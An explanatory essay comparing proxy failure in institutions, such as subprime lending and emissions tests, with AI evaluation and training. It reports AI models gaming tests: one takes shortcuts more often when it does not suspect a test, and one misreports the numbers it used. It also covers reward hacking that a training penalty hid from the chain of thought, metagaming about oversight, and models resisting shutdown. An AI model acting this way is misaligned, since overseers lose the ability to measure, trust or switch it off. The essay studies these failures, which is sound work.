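It is easy to rerun an AI model with one thing changed, but nobody can do that with the American mortgage market of 2006. In a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative, Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with an extra line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

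The rerun measures how much suspecting a test changes the model's behavior, which most evaluations leave unknown. If the extra line works only by making the model suspect a test, Fable 5.2 misbehaves at least 27 percentage points more often on this task when it doesn't suspect one. The true difference could be larger, because the model may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line. But this is one task, and an explicit label is a much cruder signal than those a model would have to notice by itself. The experiment also can't show how often Fable 5.2 suspects a test when nobody mentions one.

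Developers can also measure what happens inside a model, while investigators have to reconstruct a banker's thinking from interviews and emails. These measurements are imprecise, since a probe meant to detect test awareness may partly detect the format of the prompt, but there is no equivalent evidence for institutions.

If a model turns out badly, its developer can change the reward and retrain it, or go back to a copy saved before the problem began. A bank can't take back its loans this way. But restoring an old copy doesn't undo what the model has already done in the world, so this advantage is greatest before release.

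Oversight is the fourth advantage. A regulator has a limited number of inspectors, who often know less about engines than the engineers they inspect. Developers can have one model check everything another does, and the checker can be the stronger model. No stronger model is available to check the strongest one, but *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking by reading its chain of thought.

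A check of this kind can do better than a person in a hurry. When peralice skimmed the runs that the benchmark's graders had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so plausible that the graders seemed to have bugs. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right. The numbers the model claimed to have used in its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter.

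All these checks are also proxies. A rerun is still a test, a probe detects something correlated with what the developer cares about, and an AI overseer misses some problems too. OpenAI reports that models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight, which it calls metagaming, and warns that this reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought.

An imperfect check can still be useful. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same failures. An overseer built from a copy of the model it checks is therefore less useful than its accuracy suggests. A check also stays useful longer if nobody trains the model to pass it.

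### A repair that damages a measure

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

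| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of reward hacks grew in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half.

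Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty. In that run, open discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop. The penalty weakened the measure, but a careful reader of the reasoning could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of the penalized run. Dragan and Popa give that run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

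A repair can also damage a measure it wasn't aimed at. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to hack their rewards. When the experimenters added a KL penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written while leaving enough room for the answers to change.

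### Changing the proxy

Neth discusses several ways to correct a failing proxy and finds serious problems with all of them. One is to replace the proxy whenever it starts to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version relies on a feature's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much true value rises when the feature gets slightly more of the available resources. In Neth's example with happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), once *x* has reached 4 and *y* has fallen to 2, the sensitivity of *y* is four times that of *x*, so moving resources back to *y* raises true value.

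With many features, the person writes a proxy that includes only the most and least sensitive ones, lets the system shift resources between them, and then measures again. Under Compactness, the condition described earlier, repeating this leads to the best attainable state. But the person must be able to measure every feature, since any of them might be needed in the next proxy. Measuring sensitivity also requires measuring true value, and the features outside the current proxy must stay constant. Neth asks why anyone who could do all this would need a proxy.

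One answer is that measuring the target directly often costs too much. A motoring association can afford to road-test 20 popular models a year but not every car on sale, so it makes sense to use a cheap proxy most of the time and correct it with occasional road tests. Neth's objection is much stronger when nobody can measure the target at all.

European regulators tried this remedy when they replaced the old driving cycle with a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). They began phasing it in for new models in September 2017 and required it for all new cars a year later. Tietge and colleagues welcomed the WLTP but did not expect it to close the gap on its own, citing earlier research that suggested a substantial gap would remain.

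The new test still depended on carmakers' own figures for air and tire resistance, which would go unchecked unless someone tested cars already on the road. The official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids also depend on an assumption about how much of the time people drive on electricity, and in practice these cars emit far more.

Tietge and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to measure the target as well. A European regulation required all new cars to have a fuel meter from January 2021 and the European Commission to report the gap every year from then on. In 2027 the Commission must assess whether it could adjust each carmaker's official average to reflect emissions on the road. The adjustment would start in 2030, 18 years after the International Council on Clean Transportation began investigating the gap.

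AI developers can replace a reward model far more quickly than institutions can replace a proxy, but they have no instrument that measures honest help the way a fuel meter measures fuel use. A developer can therefore replace a reward model every month and still not know whether the new one is closer to the target. Even for fuel, which is easy to measure in liters, Tietge and colleagues wanted tests to check that the meters were accurate.

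Developers change their evaluations too. Skeptics who call for harder tests after AI passes the old ones are often accused of moving the goalposts. Neth defends these skeptics, arguing that a benchmark is a proxy for intelligence, and if a system can pass it without being generally intelligent, the sensible response is to update the proxy.

### Using several proxies

Another remedy is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them, as some machine learning researchers already do. But Neth points out that all the proxies may leave out the same thing.

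Adding a third feature, *z*, to the earlier example shows how much this can help. Suppose the limit is now

2^*x* + 2^*y* + 2^*z* ≤ 20

and true value is *x* + *y* + *z*, with no feature below zero.

| What the system maximizes | Features at zero | True value |
|---|---|---|
| *x* only | *y* and *z* | 4.17 |
| *x* and *y* equally | *z* | 6.50 |
| All three equally | None | 8.21 |

The second proxy recovers more than half of the loss, but *z* still ends up at zero. A developer who adds a test of politeness to a test of accuracy will probably get a better model, but neither test measures whether the model behaves well when unsupervised. Several AI judges trained on similar data may be little better than one proxy, since a trick that fools one could fool them all.

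### Stopping when the target declines

The remedy Neth finds most plausible requires much less measurement. People optimize the best proxy they have, stop as soon as true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are. The method doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true value might fall from the first step, but it limits the damage.

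Above all, it assumes that someone can see the decline in time. In the two-feature example that starts at (3, 3), true value rises from 6 to a peak of 6.58 when *x* is 3.58. Suppose *x* grows by 0.1 a month and people check true value monthly. If each result arrives three months late, they stop four months after the peak, with true value at about 6.04. If it arrives six months late, *x* has reached its maximum before anyone learns of the decline, and true value is down to 4.25. Subprime lenders faced this kind of delay with two-year default rates.

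People also have to work out why the target is declining. Neth points out that a proxy may be doing good while adversaries or a natural disaster make things worse overall. People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a proxy that is getting worse because outcomes are improving, as they were when subprime defaults fell from 2001 to 2003.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can give an old model and a new one the same tasks. If users' complaints rise after a release, comparing the two models can help show whether the model got worse or users began giving it harder tasks, but it can't help with harm that nobody has noticed.

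Finally, someone must be able to stop the system. Governments may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a metric that everyone knows is failing, whereas an AI model could resist being switched off. Neth writes that current language models show some evidence of such resistance, but that it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Neth still thinks that ensuring people can switch AI systems off is probably more tractable than constructing an optimal proxy for every situation.

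A developer can halt a training run at any time. Withdrawing a model that companies rely on every day is much harder, for the same reasons that Clarke says people might keep using failing systems. Stopping is therefore easiest before release, when developers know least about how the model behaves in ordinary use.
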